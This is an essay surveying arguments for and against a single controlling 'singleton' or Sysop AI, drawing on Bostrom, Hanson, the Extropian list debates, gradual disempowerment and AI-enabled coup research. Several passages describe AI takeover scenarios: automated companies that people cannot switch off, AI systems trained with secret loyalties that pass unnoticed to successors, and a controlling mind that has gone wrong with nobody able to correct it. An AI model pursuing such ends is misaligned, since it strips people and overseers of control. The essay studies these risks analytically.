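Bostrom's remedy is to change what evolution rewards. A government could tax agents that do nothing but multiply and subsidise those that live well, so that living well would no longer be a handicap. But a country that did this alone would fall behind countries that didn't, and its most competitive residents would have a reason to leave. The policy therefore has to cover everyone within reach for as long as competition lasts. For this reason, Bostrom lists avoiding bad evolutionary pathways among the things a singleton could do and rival powers might not.

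This conclusion is weaker than it looks, because a singleton needn't be a machine. If Bostrom is right about the danger, the world needs coordination that nobody can escape, but a federation might provide it.

### Burning the cosmic commons

Bostrom's other main example is the race to colonise space, which Hanson (1998) modelled mathematically in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*. In this model, colony ships ("seeds") land at stars ("oases") and grow into colonies, which launch more seeds. Colonists choose how long to grow before launching, how far and fast the seeds travel, and how tough to make them, since dust and cosmic rays will destroy many on the way.

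He assumes that the colonists vary somewhat, that colonies make their own decisions, that the process has gone on long enough for selection to take effect, and that technology has stopped improving. Most importantly, he assumes that nobody enforces property rights in unclaimed stars, so whoever lands first gets the star.

Let *x* be the distance between one landing and the next, and *T* the time between them, including the years spent growing. Let *G* be the number of new colonies that each colony can expect to found where there is no competition for stars. *G* equals the resources available for launching, divided by the cost of a seed and again by the number of seeds needed for one to survive the trip. Colonists at the very front then behave as if they were solving this problem:

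maximise *x*/*T*, subject to *G* ≥ 1.

At the solution, *G* is exactly 1, meaning that however many seeds a colony at the front launches, on average only one survives to found another colony. If each colony could found two others, some colonists would give up the extra one to launch sooner or fly further, and they would pull ahead. Others would do the same until there was no extra colony left to give up.

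Colonists who hold anything back therefore disappear from the front. Suppose a colony has enough resources to launch a thousand seeds, and one seed in a thousand survives. A colony that puts everything into seeds founds one new colony on average. A colony that keeps a tenth of its resources for concerts and gardens launches 900 seeds and founds 0.9. If each type starts with a thousand colonies at the front, the first type stays at a thousand, while the second falls to about 350 after ten generations and about five after fifty.

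The savers could wait until they had grown enough to have both the gardens and a thousand seeds. At a growth rate of 1% a year, that would take them between ten and eleven years. But their seeds would then arrive more than ten years late, at stars the spenders had already taken.

Colonists in the model would also spend heavily for a small advantage. If only one plain seed in a trillion survives a journey, halving the death rate per light year raises the odds to one in a million, so a colony should be willing to spend up to a million times the resources on each tougher seed. Hanson compared the process to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and moves on. Colonists who fell behind would mostly hurry to catch up, as long as they kept their ancestors' preferences.

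Hanson wrote the paper partly to explain why nobody has seen aliens, since a wave of fast colonization that had already passed might leave quiet regions like ours. Nobody has observed such a wave, so the model shows what follows from its assumptions but cannot show that they are true. In the model, the first wave leaves behind resources that cannot support rapid growth, and Hanson says that slower waves of colonists with different values might use them. A second wave moving at 79% of the speed of the first would reach about half the volume. He thought that neglecting these later waves was perhaps the most serious gap in his analysis.

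### Property rights and treaties

Bostrom says that Hanson's model predicts this waste without a singleton. Hanson's own condition is narrower, that there are no property rights in unclaimed stars. If the powers on Earth divided up the stars before anyone left, and could punish anyone who took another's share, they would have no reason to race, even if they remained rivals in everything else. This would be hard to enforce because the police would have to catch ships already moving at a substantial fraction of the speed of light.

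Partial control might help a little. In March 1998, Wei Dai, another member of the Extropians list, asked Hanson about a universe divided into regions, each with control over its own territory. Hanson had said that regions would still fear falling behind their neighbours. Dai suggested this would matter only at the borders, leaving the interiors fairly untouched. Hanson doubted they would stay untouched for very long, but said somebody would have to build a model to find out. *Space races*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, makes a different objection. Hanson's colonists take short hops and so pass through many generations, but *Space races* describes settlement over such long distances that there are only a few generations, so selection has less opportunity to act.

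Bostrom also lists arms races, with future nanotechnology weapons in mind. Two rivals who each spend a tenth of their income on weapons may be no safer than if neither had, and he points out that the money is gone even if they never go to war. He also lists extreme inequality, as when one state or person gets superintelligence first and takes whatever it likes. That winner might well form a singleton, but Bostrom thinks a singleton set up beforehand could have shared the benefits more fairly.

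Treaties have helped reduce nuclear arsenals without a singleton. The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in the mid-1980s and has roughly 12,000 now. But much of the reduction followed the collapse of the Soviet Union, and a state can leave a treaty, as the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. Supporters of a singleton can fairly argue that an agreement lasts only until someone wants to break it. Opponents can answer that smaller arsenals and no nuclear war are a much better outcome than one would expect if supporters were right.

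### Moloch and the fish farmers

The best-known later version of this argument is *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander. It describes "multipolar traps", in which competitors who sacrifice something they value for an advantage beat those who don't, until everyone has sacrificed it and nobody is ahead. Alexander calls the force behind these traps Moloch, after a god to whom people sacrificed children.

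One of his examples is a lake with a thousand fish farms. Each farm would earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but its waste costs every farm $1 a month, so none of them earns anything. Filters costing $300 a month would leave each farm with a $700 profit. Once everyone has a filter, though, every farmer can see that if he alone switches his off, he will make $999 while the rest make $699.

Alexander's eventual solution is a "Gardener", a superintelligence that would look after human values and keep competition from eroding them. *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a reply on the blog Nintil, argues that he is too pessimistic. It suggests relaxing his apparent assumption that people are 100% selfish to 95%.

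This small change doesn't save the lake, at least if it means caring about other people's money a twentieth as much as your own. The farmer gains $299 by turning off his filter and costs his neighbours $999, which he would count as about $50. To keep it on, he would have to value their money about 30% as much as his own. Caring a twentieth as much is enough when the harm to others is more than twenty times the gain, and there are many such cases. But in Bostrom's scenarios kindness puts an agent at a disadvantage, so selection may reduce it unless kind agents do better together than selfish ones do.

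The more practical answer is that the farmers only need an inspector for their lake. The authority that resolves a trap only has to cover those caught in it, and most traps don't involve the whole world. The best case for a singleton comes from the traps that do, such as an arms race between great powers or a rush for unclaimed stars.

### An economy without people

Two later works apply the argument to ordinary companies and governments in the near future. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*, Andrew Critch (2021) imagines software that can do a manager's job. Companies that don't adopt it fall behind. The automated companies trade mostly with one another, forming what he calls the "production web", and sell people wonderful things at very low prices. Regulators can't follow what is happening, and nobody can show in court that customers are worse off. By the time people realise that the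 companies' aims don't include human survival, people depend on the companies too much to switch them off. The machines eventually use up the farmland, the drinking water or the oxygen.

Critch retells the story several times with changes. In one version engineers lose their jobs before managers, and in another the banks automate instead of being bypassed. Every version ends the same way, because the pressure to produce faster doesn't depend on who gives in to it first. In his similar military example, two countries each build an automatic system to deter the other from attacking, one system malfunctions, and everybody dies in a war that neither country wanted.

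Critch wants to reduce competitive pressure to a tolerable level and design more cooperative ways for companies and countries to deal with one another, but he doesn't ask for a singleton. A reviewer objected that his essay assumes too much efficiency, since big companies can stay inefficient for a long time and customers can revolt. A deeper problem is that an automated company that really served its shareholders could compete just as hard and then give them the proceeds. Critch's companies instead have opaque aims that their training happened to produce. His story is therefore partly about badly designed AI, and competition matters mainly because it stops anyone from taking the time to fix it.

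*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) explains why trouble might come even without such a flaw. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well largely because they need people. By its figures, about 60% of American GDP has gone to workers for over a century, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. Governments need taxpayers. If machines do the work better, money stops flowing mainly to workers, and a state funded by taxes on AI profits has little reason to listen to its citizens. Companies can use their new wealth to influence politics and public opinion, which makes it harder for people to use either to protect themselves.

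Their two degrees of disempowerment closely match Bostrom's two ways of being outcompeted. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich or get richer while their influence on the economy shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid them for land and energy until they can't afford necessities. The worry is that relative disempowerment leads to absolute disempowerment, because people with no influence can't defend their property.

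*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, describes a possible early stage in which workers compete with other people who use AI, before they compete with independent machines. If the people using AI win while producing work that reflects human values less well, the economy can drift away from those values even if every job still has a person in it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual accounts of this kind for assuming that technical progress continues without interruption while people lose power. A financial crash or a political revolt might well interrupt that progress.

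Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing this. They propose measuring and protecting human influence. Their argument gives surprisingly little support to a singleton, because a world government that no longer needed people's labour would have as little reason to serve them as a national one, and people couldn't escape it by moving to another country. It would have to care about people for some other reason, so Yudkowsky's problem of giving a machine good aims and keeping them good would remain.

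### Whether goodness can compete

In a talk on whether goodness can compete, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) thinks that people often confuse the problem of races that leave every racer worse off with the problem of contests in which bad values have an advantage over good ones. He thinks Alexander's essay does this too.

If everyone would prefer a slower race, they can all gain from an agreement to slow down. The agreement may be hard to enforce, but nobody wants it to fail. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about such agreements, partly because better technology may help people make credible promises. His standard example is Hanson's race.

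Agreements don't help against what he calls locusts, agents that want only to grow and consume as fast as possible. Two colonists who want gardens can agree to burn fewer stars, but a locust likes burning them, so it has no reason to sign such an agreement and would break it if it did.

One reply is that patient agents can copy whatever the locusts do. Carlsmith calls this the "strategy-stealing assumption", a term from the AI researcher Paul Christiano. A colony that loves music can put off making music, launch all thousand of its seeds, and enjoy itself once the race is over. Until then it behaves just as a locust would, so selection doesn't favor locusts over it. This answers much of Hanson's model and of Bostrom's second dystopia, provided that the race ends, that there is something left to enjoy, and that centuries of self-denial don't change what the colonists want.

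It works badly if winning means destroying the resources at stake. In Carlsmith's example, locusts burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster, which nobody who wanted to use the galaxy would do. How much this matters depends on how far apart the competitors start. If a careful civilisation expands 1% more slowly than locusts that set out from a neighbouring star at the same time, it still ends up with a ball of space whose radius is about fifty times the original distance between them, provided that settlers can defend their stars and ships can fly past them. The most worrying locusts are those that people might create at home, because two factions from the same planet start with almost no distance between them, and the locusts then take nearly everything.

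To prevent that, someone would have to stop everyone else from making such minds, or at least from letting them become powerful. This is the strongest argument for a singleton in the evolutionary case, because a voluntary treaty isn't enough here. Carlsmith thinks the best futures would need a good deal of this control, but the prospect frightens him. It reminds him of Cronus, the Greek god who ate his children so that they couldn't overthrow him. He also doubts that a locust world would be as empty as people assume, because its inhabitants would have to be clever enough to build spaceships, and consciousness might come with any mind that understands itself well. He thinks such a world might be like nature today, which some people admire and others find horrible.

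### Hanson's doubt about control

Hanson accepts much of the premise. He told the list in July 2003 that nobody can take over evolution in the long run without unified control over the universe. Hanson (2008) argued that the behaviour of our descendants on the frontier depends on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era. He disagrees about whether strong coordination would be better.

Robin Hanson is much less gloomy than Bostrom about what competition produces. In *The Age of Em* (2016), he describes a world of uploads who work most of their waking hours for wages near subsistence. He thinks their lives would be worth living, since most people in history were poor and few seem to have thought otherwise of their own lives. He also points out that our values came from competition and changed a great deal in the process. Our ancestors would have disliked much of how we live, but we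 are glad they couldn't veto it, and he sees no strong reason to give our generation a veto over how our descendants live.

Hanson would rather rely on law. In "Prefer Law to Values" (2009), he argued that people who share the world with robots should care more about whether the robots obey the law than whether they share human values. Someone who retires abroad, for example, wants neighbours who respect property and contracts, but can tolerate their different taste in music. Hanson also accuses people who worry about AI of wanting too much control over the values that shape the future, according to Carlsmith. Carlsmith finds parts of this criticism unconvincing but thinks Hanson has identified a real discomfort.

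The law is a good answer as long as those with most of the power have a reason to keep it. Kulveit and colleagues fear that they will lose that reason. Hanson is confident because he expects robots to need the same courts and contracts to deal with one another. If they do, cheating the humans might put everyone's property at risk, but if robots can write a separate law for themselves, that law won't protect anyone else.

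His doubt about control is harder to answer. Bostrom compares competition with a singleton that keeps the good things and removes the waste, but people would get whatever singleton they managed to build. One founded in 1600 to protect what its founders valued might have protected music, but also slavery and the burning of heretics.

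## The case against a single controlling system

Hanson feared that people would get a singleton built to suit its founders' preferences. An older Extropian objection was that even with good preferences, nobody at the centre could know enough to run a society well.

### Order without a planner

More (1991), in *Order Without Orderers*, made this case nine years before the list argued about the Sysop. He distinguished spontaneous orders, which nobody designed, such as languages, crystals and free markets, from constructed ones, such as cars, paintings and computer programs. He accepted that constructed order is sometimes better, as in an essay, but argued that it can be only as complex as its designers can grasp. He thought a whole society was far too complex for that. He also liked that a market has no purpose of its own, because this lets it serve people with many different purposes.

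The argument from knowledge goes back to the economist Friedrich Hayek (1945), who complained in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* that his colleagues treated planning as a calculation. They assumed that the planner already knew what everyone wanted and what resources existed, and had only to work out the best match. But nobody has that information. Much of it is facts about a particular time and place, such as which steamer is about to sail half empty or which machine is idle. These facts change daily, and statistics leave them out. Hayek concluded that the "man on the spot" should make the decisions.

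The man on the spot also needs to know something about everywhere else, and he learns it from prices. In Hayek's example, tin becomes scarce because a source has failed or somebody has found a new use for it. The users of tin don't need to know which. They see a higher price and use less, makers of substitutes get more orders, and the adjustment spreads through the economy although hardly anyone knows what started it.

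Producers, More added, often can't explain what they know. A good shopkeeper may handle customers in ways he has never noticed and so couldn't describe to a ministry. According to More, planners would fail no matter how powerful their computers were.

This argument is strong against a human ministry but weaker against a mind that runs the hardware on which everybody lives, because such a mind could read the shopkeeper's habits directly. Hayek allowed that a single mind with all the information might conceivably reach the same answer as the market. The Sysop was also supposed to stop people from coercing one another, and nobody had proposed that it plan the economy. Somebody has to prevent coercion in More's market too. More wrote that markets need secure rights to life, liberty and property, but he left open whether protecting those rights takes a state.

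Hayek's problem still applies on a smaller scale, because the people involved usually know best whether a shove was an assault or a rugby tackle. A court can ask them afterwards, but a Sysop that prevents assaults has to tell the difference before the shove happens.

More also had a reason to expect peace without a ruler. He cited the political scientist Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments, in which cooperative strategies did well when players met repeatedly. Suppose two neighbours each gain 3 points in every year that they cooperate. If one cheats, he gains 5 that year, but the other never trusts him again and both get 1 a year from then on. Let *w* be the chance that they will still be neighbours next year. Cooperating is worth 3/(1 − *w*) in total, and cheating is worth 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*), so cooperating is better whenever *w* is above one half. More thought *w* would be far higher than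 that for people who lived for centuries.

The calculation assumes that the victim survives to retaliate. Yudkowsky feared an aggressor who could destroy his neighbour in one move and so wouldn't have to worry about retaliation.

### Sandberg and Atkins

The most thorough exchange on the list took place in August 2001. Brian Atkins, a founder of the Singularity Institute, had called the Sysop "a pretty well accepted future solar system scenario." Sandberg replied with a "Groupthink warning", saying that the scenario was well accepted by a very small group of people who spent a lot of time talking to each other. Atkins (2001) quoted the warning in his reply, *Re: Stem Cell Debate*. He then asked what stable outcome there could be besides a Sysop or everybody's death, and Sandberg (2001) responded in *Re: Sysops and enlightened despots*.

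He started from the old idea of the enlightened despot. He argued that such rulers govern badly because they need accurate information about everyone's preferences, which no human can have. A machine might do better, but it would have to handle about as much information as the rest of society combined.

Atkins's reply didn't address the point about preferences. But in a message to another member that day, he denied that the Sysop had anything to do with central planning, since people could live however they liked so long as they didn't interfere with anyone who objected. On that description, the Sysop would need to know only who objected to what, which is far less than a planner has to know, but it would still need to know whether anyone objected to the rugby tackle.

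Sandberg's second point was that whenever anything in society became more complex, the ruler would have to grow to keep ahead of it. Either growth would have to stop, or society would end up inside a machine that used most of its resources to monitor itself. Eugene Leitl had already asked on the list, in *Fwd: Earthweb from transadmin*, how large the system would be and how much it would leave for everyone else.

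Atkins (2001), in *Re: Sysops and enlightened despots*, thought the Sysop's cost would be steady and bearable, like that of electricity or government. In his view, the Sysop would have to be as intelligent as the most intelligent being under its protection, but it wouldn't need their combined capacity. Once it had analysed something new, it could store the "recipe" and recognise the thing next time. It could also send copies of itself wherever they were needed.

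Sandberg and Atkins disagreed about how many resources it takes to watch a system. Suppose that watching a system takes a fraction *r* of the resources the system uses, and that the watchers need watchers of their own at the same rate, and so on without end. Sandberg took *r* to be close to 100%, while Atkins assumed that it was small. All the layers of watchers together use *r* + *r*² + *r*³ + ... = *r*/(1 − *r*) times the resources that the rest of society uses. If *r* is 10%, they use about 11% as much as the rest of society, and if *r* is 50%, they use just as much. The total grows without limit as *r* approaches 100%.

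Stored recipes would keep the Sysop small in a society that mostly repeated itself, but the Extropians wanted people to keep turning into things nobody had seen before, and there would be no recipes for those. In his reply, Atkins also concedes a limit that Yudkowsky's description had left out. If the Sysop must always match the cleverest person alive, nobody can be allowed to outgrow it, so people can improve themselves only as fast as it does.

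Sandberg also questioned the scheme's underlying assumption that some technologies are so instantly devastating that as few people as possible should handle them. Atkins replied that he didn't rely on it. He said he would dislike even a small catastrophe that killed 100,000 people, and that the Sysop would let everyone have the technology and stop only its use against others. His reply makes the Sysop more attractive, but it also weakens the case that one is necessary, because dealing with disasters of that size doesn't require a universal operating system.

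### Threats that no computation can identify

Sandberg's most ambitious objection was that some threats may be undecidable, meaning no finite amount of computing could establish whether they are dangerous. A Sysop would then have to either confine everybody to the technologies it understood or let through risks it couldn't recognise. Atkins asked for an example. He thought the Sysop could simulate anything it came across to see how it behaved, unless the thing was bigger than the Sysop.

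Alan Turing had supplied a close relative of such an example in 1936. He proved that no program can tell, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop or run for ever. This is the halting problem, and the reasoning carries over to danger:

1. Suppose that somebody has a checker which examines any program and always answers correctly, "safe" or "dangerous".
2. Write a new program that runs the checker on the new program's own code.
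3. If the answer is "dangerous", the new program stops and does nothing. If the answer is "safe", it does something dangerous.
4. The checker is wrong either way, so no such checker can exist.

Simulation doesn't solve this problem. A program may behave well for a million simulated years and misbehave in the next, so the watcher never learns when it is safe to stop watching. Simulating a torture chamber to find out what happens inside would also mean torturing the simulated people in it.

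Turing's theorem strictly applies only to machines with unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of possible states, so in principle one could follow it until a state repeated. But this is impractical, because even 300 bits of memory allow more states than there are atoms in the observable universe.

The theorem still rules out less than Sandberg needed. Nobody can build a checker that sorts every program correctly, but people do build checkers that label a program "safe" only when it is, and otherwise return "can't tell". A controller could run the programs that pass and refuse the rest. Linux does something similar when users load small programs into its core. It rejects any program that it can't show will finish and stay within its own memory. Peterson, Miller and Duettmann, in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, describe a more impressive case, seL4, an operating-system core with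 a mathematical proof of its security. It withstood a full-scale staged attack, which they say no other software had done.

Under such a policy, the controller refuses many harmless things because nobody has proved them harmless. The restrictions on minds could be enormous. The proof for seL4 shows that the code does what a written specification requires, but nobody has a specification of "will never coerce anyone" that would fit a person. Hardly anyone alive today would pass such a test, and someone who wanted to become smarter would have to wait until the Sysop could prove what the smarter version would do.

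A Sysop might avoid most of this by stopping harmful acts instead of predicting them. An ordinary operating system blocks a program's attempt to write to forbidden memory when it happens. It doesn't have to predict the attempt, so the halting problem doesn't arise. Yudkowsky's "illegal operation" error works the same way. The method fails when the harm is too quick to interrupt, or when the computation is itself the harm, as in the sealed community of tormented minds that he wanted the Sysop to prevent. In those cases, Sandberg was right that a controller has to choose between restricting people and accepting risk, though he was wrong to think the choice must be all or nothing.

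### Living with disasters

Sandberg called stable states "dead states". He preferred a society in what physicists call a self-organised critical state, where disasters happen and countermeasures emerge. The standard example is a sandpile built one grain at a time. Its sides steepen until it is always close to collapse, and each new grain may then do nothing or start an avalanche of any size.

Atkins objected that he wanted stability only at the foundation. He compared the Sysop to the American Constitution, which prevents certain things without limiting what people build on top of it. He considered Sandberg's alternative a gamble.

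If a closely connected civilisation behaves like a sandpile, only its size limits how large a disaster can be, so a disaster could kill everybody. Suppose such a civilisation has ten billion people, and once a decade a disaster kills at least a million of them. If disasters ten times as large are ten times as rare, one large enough to kill everybody happens about once every 100,000 years. If disasters a hundred times as large are only ten times as rare, it happens about once every 1,000 years.

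People can develop countermeasures to a danger only if some of them survive it. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) made this his main reason for treating existential risks separately, since people can't learn by trial and error from a disaster that kills everyone. Sandberg agreed that these risks were serious, but he thought a Sysop could make them worse. While searching for threats, it might encounter one it couldn't handle, and everyone might die because it had kept them from dispersing. Atkins replied that the Sysop would warn everyone it could.

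Dispersal improves Sandberg's odds because it splits people into separate groups, so a disaster that strikes one doesn't spread to the others. This would work against an accident or a plague, but not against an enemy that set out to follow the survivors.

Sandberg admitted that his proposal was "complex, messy and hard to analyse in detail", and he complained that simple solutions have an unfair advantage in debate. The complaint had some merit, because he had been asked to describe the future defences of a society whose supposed strength was that nobody could foresee them. But Atkins was entitled to answer that they both bore the burden of proof.

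### One system or ten

Twelve days before his exchange with Atkins, Sandberg had said in *Re: GEEKS: Linus Torvalds on Bill Joy* that the possibility of a technological nightmare was a good argument for diversity. A Sysop would be a single point of failure for all of civilisation, which is a part whose breakdown stops everything and which engineers try to avoid.

How much this matters depends on numbers that nobody has. Yudkowsky gave the Sysop a 30% chance of success, but when den Otter asked about that figure, Yudkowsky replied that he had pulled it "out of thin air." If we assume, more generously, that any controlling system has a 30% chance of going bad, a world with one system has a 30% chance of losing everything. With ten systems that fail independently, the chance that all of them go bad is about six in a million, but the chance that at least one does is 97%.

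Both figures are correct, and each side can quote the one it likes. What decides between them is whether the damage spreads. Let *q* be the chance that a system which has gone bad goes on to destroy or conquer all the others. Ten systems then escape that fate with probability (1 − 0.3*q*)¹⁰, compared with 70% for a single system:

| Chance that a bad system overcomes the rest | Chance that ten systems avoid total loss |
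|---|---|
| 1% | 97% |
| 5% | 86% |
| 12% | 69% |
| 50% | 20% |
| 100% | 3% |

Ten systems are less likely than one to end in total loss if *q* is below about 12%, and more likely if it is higher. Even with ten systems, though, an average of three of the ten communities would live under a bad one.

The good systems might also defend one another. If they can hold off the bad ones whenever at least five of the ten are good, everything is lost only when six or more go bad, which happens about 5% of the time, much less than 30%. But the good systems would have to act together before the first bad one grew too strong for them, and the systems' faults would have to be independent, which they won't be if everyone copies the same design.

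### Nobody outside to correct it

Jim Fehlinger raised another worry with Yudkowsky in March 2001. "Forever is such a long time", he wrote, and wondered what would happen if the Sysop changed in some unforeseen way and needed "a mid-Eternity course correction". He also asked whether people could leave the Sysop behind, alone or all together.

Yudkowsky answered that a Sysop is just a Friendly superintelligence that has decided on a certain arrangement. If the arrangement broke down badly enough, the superintelligence would notice and drop it, and people could then leave in a lifeboat. Atkins similarly assured "Reason", another member of the list, that getting rid of the Sysop would still be possible and "just would require convincing the Sysop" that this was the friendliest thing to do.

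These answers cover a sound mind that chooses a bad arrangement, but Fehlinger was asking about a mind that had itself gone wrong. Such a mind is badly placed to notice its own faults. Human institutions handle this problem by giving the judgement to somebody else. Voters remove governments, courts overrule ministers, and if those fail, people can see from a neighbouring country that they could live differently. A single system with no equals has nobody to correct it in these ways. It could split itself into parts that check each other, but the parts would need enough independence to overrule the whole, which would remove much of the case for having one controller.

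Freedom to leave is a cruder safeguard, and the Extropians put great weight on it. In his *Extropian Principles*, More accepted that an open society could contain rigid and hierarchical communities as long as individuals could leave them. Yudkowsky's lifeboat would be available only after the Sysop had decided that its own arrangement had failed, because someone who left could found a hell polis. No system can therefore guarantee both an unconditional right to leave and the prevention of every hell.

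The people under a Sysop wouldn't have agreed to it, either. *The Sysop and the Cassandra*, a recollection published in 2025, objects that a benevolent dictator is still a dictator. It describes an early talk Yudkowsky gave at a Foresight Institute conference around 2001. Five people came, and they were amused and critical.

Reason argued more carefully that a libertarian society can't exist, because somebody has to coerce anyone who would set up a different kind of society. Atkins answered that the Sysop would coerce only people who were trying to coerce others. Most people would accept that principle for muggers, but they disagree about whether taxes, strikes, evictions or strict parenting count as coercion. A Sysop would bind everyone to one answer for ever.

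No existing state has everybody's consent, so the lack of universal consent can't be a decisive objection unless it is also decisive against states such as France. But people in France can vote, emigrate and argue about the rules. When Leitl demanded a better defence of the proposal, Yudkowsky wrote that he had no responsibility to convince him and couldn't see what difference Leitl's opinion made to the world. That reply is fair for most research, but it is harder to accept from someone whose project, if it worked, would determine what Leitl could do with his own atoms.

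### The people who build it

Yudkowsky argued that power corrupts humans because of how they evolved and that an AI needn't share this weakness. Even if he was right about the AI, its builders would still be human, and anyone who can build a machine that rules the world can also build one that obeys him. In his *Principles*, More wanted rules to bind legislators and enforcers without exception because coercive power corrupts. But it is hard to enforce any rule against someone who controls the AI that enforces it.

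Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, researchers at Forethought, studied this danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They note that seizing a country has always required many willing people, including soldiers, officials who process orders and technicians who keep the power on. Coups have failed because some of these people refused. If AI systems do this work, a leader may need almost no one's cooperation.

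"AI-Enabled Coups" describes three dangers. A head of state or a company could replace staff with AI systems loyal to one person. Somebody could train a secret loyalty into a system that appears to serve everybody, and because AI increasingly helps to build AI, the loyalty might pass to later generations unnoticed. A few people could have sole access to unmatched abilities in strategy, weapons design or hacking. The paper's proposed remedies include outside audits for hidden loyalties, rules that stop AI systems from helping with a coup, and sharing powerful abilities among several independent bodies so that each can watch the others.

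The report relies on scenarios, since nobody has carried out such a coup, and it wasn't written about the Sysop. But it fills a gap in Yudkowsky's account, which says little about the months when a few people at a well-meaning laboratory would control the machine before it became incorruptible. A world with several powers would still face this danger, because each of them could suffer a coup of its own, but the other powers would survive it and might oppose it.

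### Many systems that check one another

Critics of the Sysop needed an alternative to answer Atkins, and the most detailed one came from Christine Peterson, Mark S. Miller and Allison Duettmann of the Foresight Institute. They regard civilisation as already a superintelligence, made up of people, companies, states and machines that mostly deal with one another by consent. They think it is fairly safe because it has no overall goal. They would add advanced AI to it as many separate systems working for different people, with none able to dominate.

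The main argument against building one benevolent ruler is that people who know enough to give the first superintelligence exactly the right goal presumably also know enough to stop it from taking over. On this view, they should stop it instead, because that doesn't require anyone to settle what is good for humanity. The argument is plausible but not conclusive, since an obedient first system does nothing to restrain a second one built by someone who skipped the precautions.

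Like Atkins, Peterson and colleagues take the American Constitution as a model, but they draw the opposite lesson from it, valuing the conflict between its branches where Atkins valued its fixed foundation. They say its framers were trying to avoid tyranny rather than design the best possible government, and accepted slowness and gridlock in order to do so. Peterson and colleagues credit the Constitution with keeping most of its integrity for 150 years. That is a good record for a human institution, although it includes a civil war, but a superintelligence might go through the equivalent of 150 years of politics within hours.

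The physical side of the plan is less decentralised than it sounds. It calls for a network of automatic watchers to stop attacks that use nanotechnology. The watchers would also watch each other, and would reveal nothing to humans unless an agreed alarm went off. Once in place, the network would hold "an effective monopoly of force". By Bostrom's definition, it would be a singleton if it could prevent every threat to its own supremacy, even though no person or single mind would be in charge of it.

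The transition to such a network is the hardest part. Everyone would have to switch it on at the same moment, but anyone who could build it a little early could also attack first. Each side might attack only because it feared that the other was about to. The paper acknowledges, "We see no simple answer to this challenge."

The decentralised plan also depends on computers that nobody can break into. Companies reportedly rarely adopt a security measure that costs even 3% more than the insecure alternative. Hardware that users could trust would be at least ten times as expensive to run. Ethereum, a shared computer whose results thousands of machines check by repeating each other's work, is at least ten thousand times as expensive again. A Sysop could impose secure machines on everybody, whereas a decentralised world has to wait until people want to pay for them.

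In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler proposed a different way to avoid a single ruler, arguing that people could have superintelligent abilities without creating a superintelligent agent. One AI service would design chips, another would test them, a third would translate, and others would develop new services on request. Each would do a limited job with limited resources and then stop. The services could improve one another very quickly, but the improvement would happen across a whole industry, not inside one agent with its own plans. People could have separately built services check each other's work, and collusion would be hard between systems that share no memory and gain nothing from it.

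The obvious difficulty is that customers like agents, because a system that can pursue a goal for days without asking for instructions is more useful than one that waits for them. Companies have been eager to build such agents. Drexler didn't deny that people could build them, but he thought that good services should come first and would help manage them. Services also obey whoever pays, so they do little to prevent a coup.

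Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, focuses on the balance between attack and defence. His essay *My Techno-Optimism* (2023) called for "d/acc" (defensive or decentralised acceleration). He wants people to speed up technologies that help them protect themselves, such as vaccines, clean indoor air, secure software and better ways of checking what is true. If defence is easy, small communities can look after themselves and nobody has a good excuse for ruling them. In terms of the ten systems, he is trying to lower *q*.

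Buterin doubts that this will be enough if superintelligence comes soon. In a follow-up in January 2025 he suggested, as a last resort, that governments should be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two. Large AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies signed a permit each week, and the permit would cover every chip or none, so that the signatories couldn't favour their friends. This is a strange proposal from a decentraliser, but a sensible one, because the three bodies could shut down all the chips but couldn't tell anyone what to do with them. That power would be much less useful to a would-be tyrant than a Sysop.

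### Old members of the list, a quarter of a century on

More returned to the subject in 2025 with two essays on his blog, *Extropic Thoughts*. "Putting Brakes on the Singularity" came out in June. According to *Okay, here are the answers to your questions*, a chatbot's summary posted on a message board, he argues that old business habits, badly organised companies, conflicting regulations and public distrust will slow everything down, so there will be a surge of progress but no explosion. "The Non-Singular Singularity" followed in August. In a line quoted by one reader, he asks whether people can keep accelerating change while avoiding both an intelligence explosion and a future that nobody can predict.

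More has long held this view. In a comment that Yudkowsky (1998) passed on to the list in *Human AI to superhuman*, he had "no doubt" that AI would reach the human level but doubted that it would go straight on to drastic superintelligence. If he is right, institutions have time to respond, so no emergency justifies a single controller. But the obstacles he describes mainly slow the rest of the world's adoption of AI, and they may do little to slow a laboratory that uses its own AI to build the next one.

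On 9 January 2026, the Human+ AI Project hosted an unmoderated online debate between More, Sandberg, Yudkowsky and the futurist Natasha Vita-More. Stellar Moments' *Four Thinkers, One Question* (2026), an unsigned summary, gives the fullest account. Yudkowsky no longer wanted anyone to build a superintelligence, so the debate was about the power needed to prevent one. More said that only a global authoritarian regime could do it, and that such a regime would itself be an existential threat to freedom. He also argued that going without advanced AI would do harm, because everyone is dying of old age and advanced AI might cure it.

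More asked why many AIs with different designs and training should all turn against people. Yudkowsky replied that an AI with a thousand goals, none of them friendly to you, will treat you just as badly as an AI with one. His answer matters for the argument from diversity because variety protects people only if some of the AIs turn out well. Ten independent systems are very unlikely to all go bad if each has a 30% chance of doing so, but if each has a 99% chance, all ten will go bad about 90% of the time.

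Sandberg took a position between the two. He defended the Swiss cheese model from safety engineering, in which several imperfect layers of protection cover one another's holes. If each of four layers independently misses one threat in ten, one threat in ten thousand gets through all of them. With a thousand threats a year, that still means about one failure a decade, and he conceded that the layers would eventually fail. This is acceptable if people can recover from the failure, but recovery was also the weak point of his sandpile in 2001. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026), written by a supporter of the transhumanist side, reports a related call for a "technological immune system", with vaccines against engineered diseases and "lawyer bots" against harmful AI.

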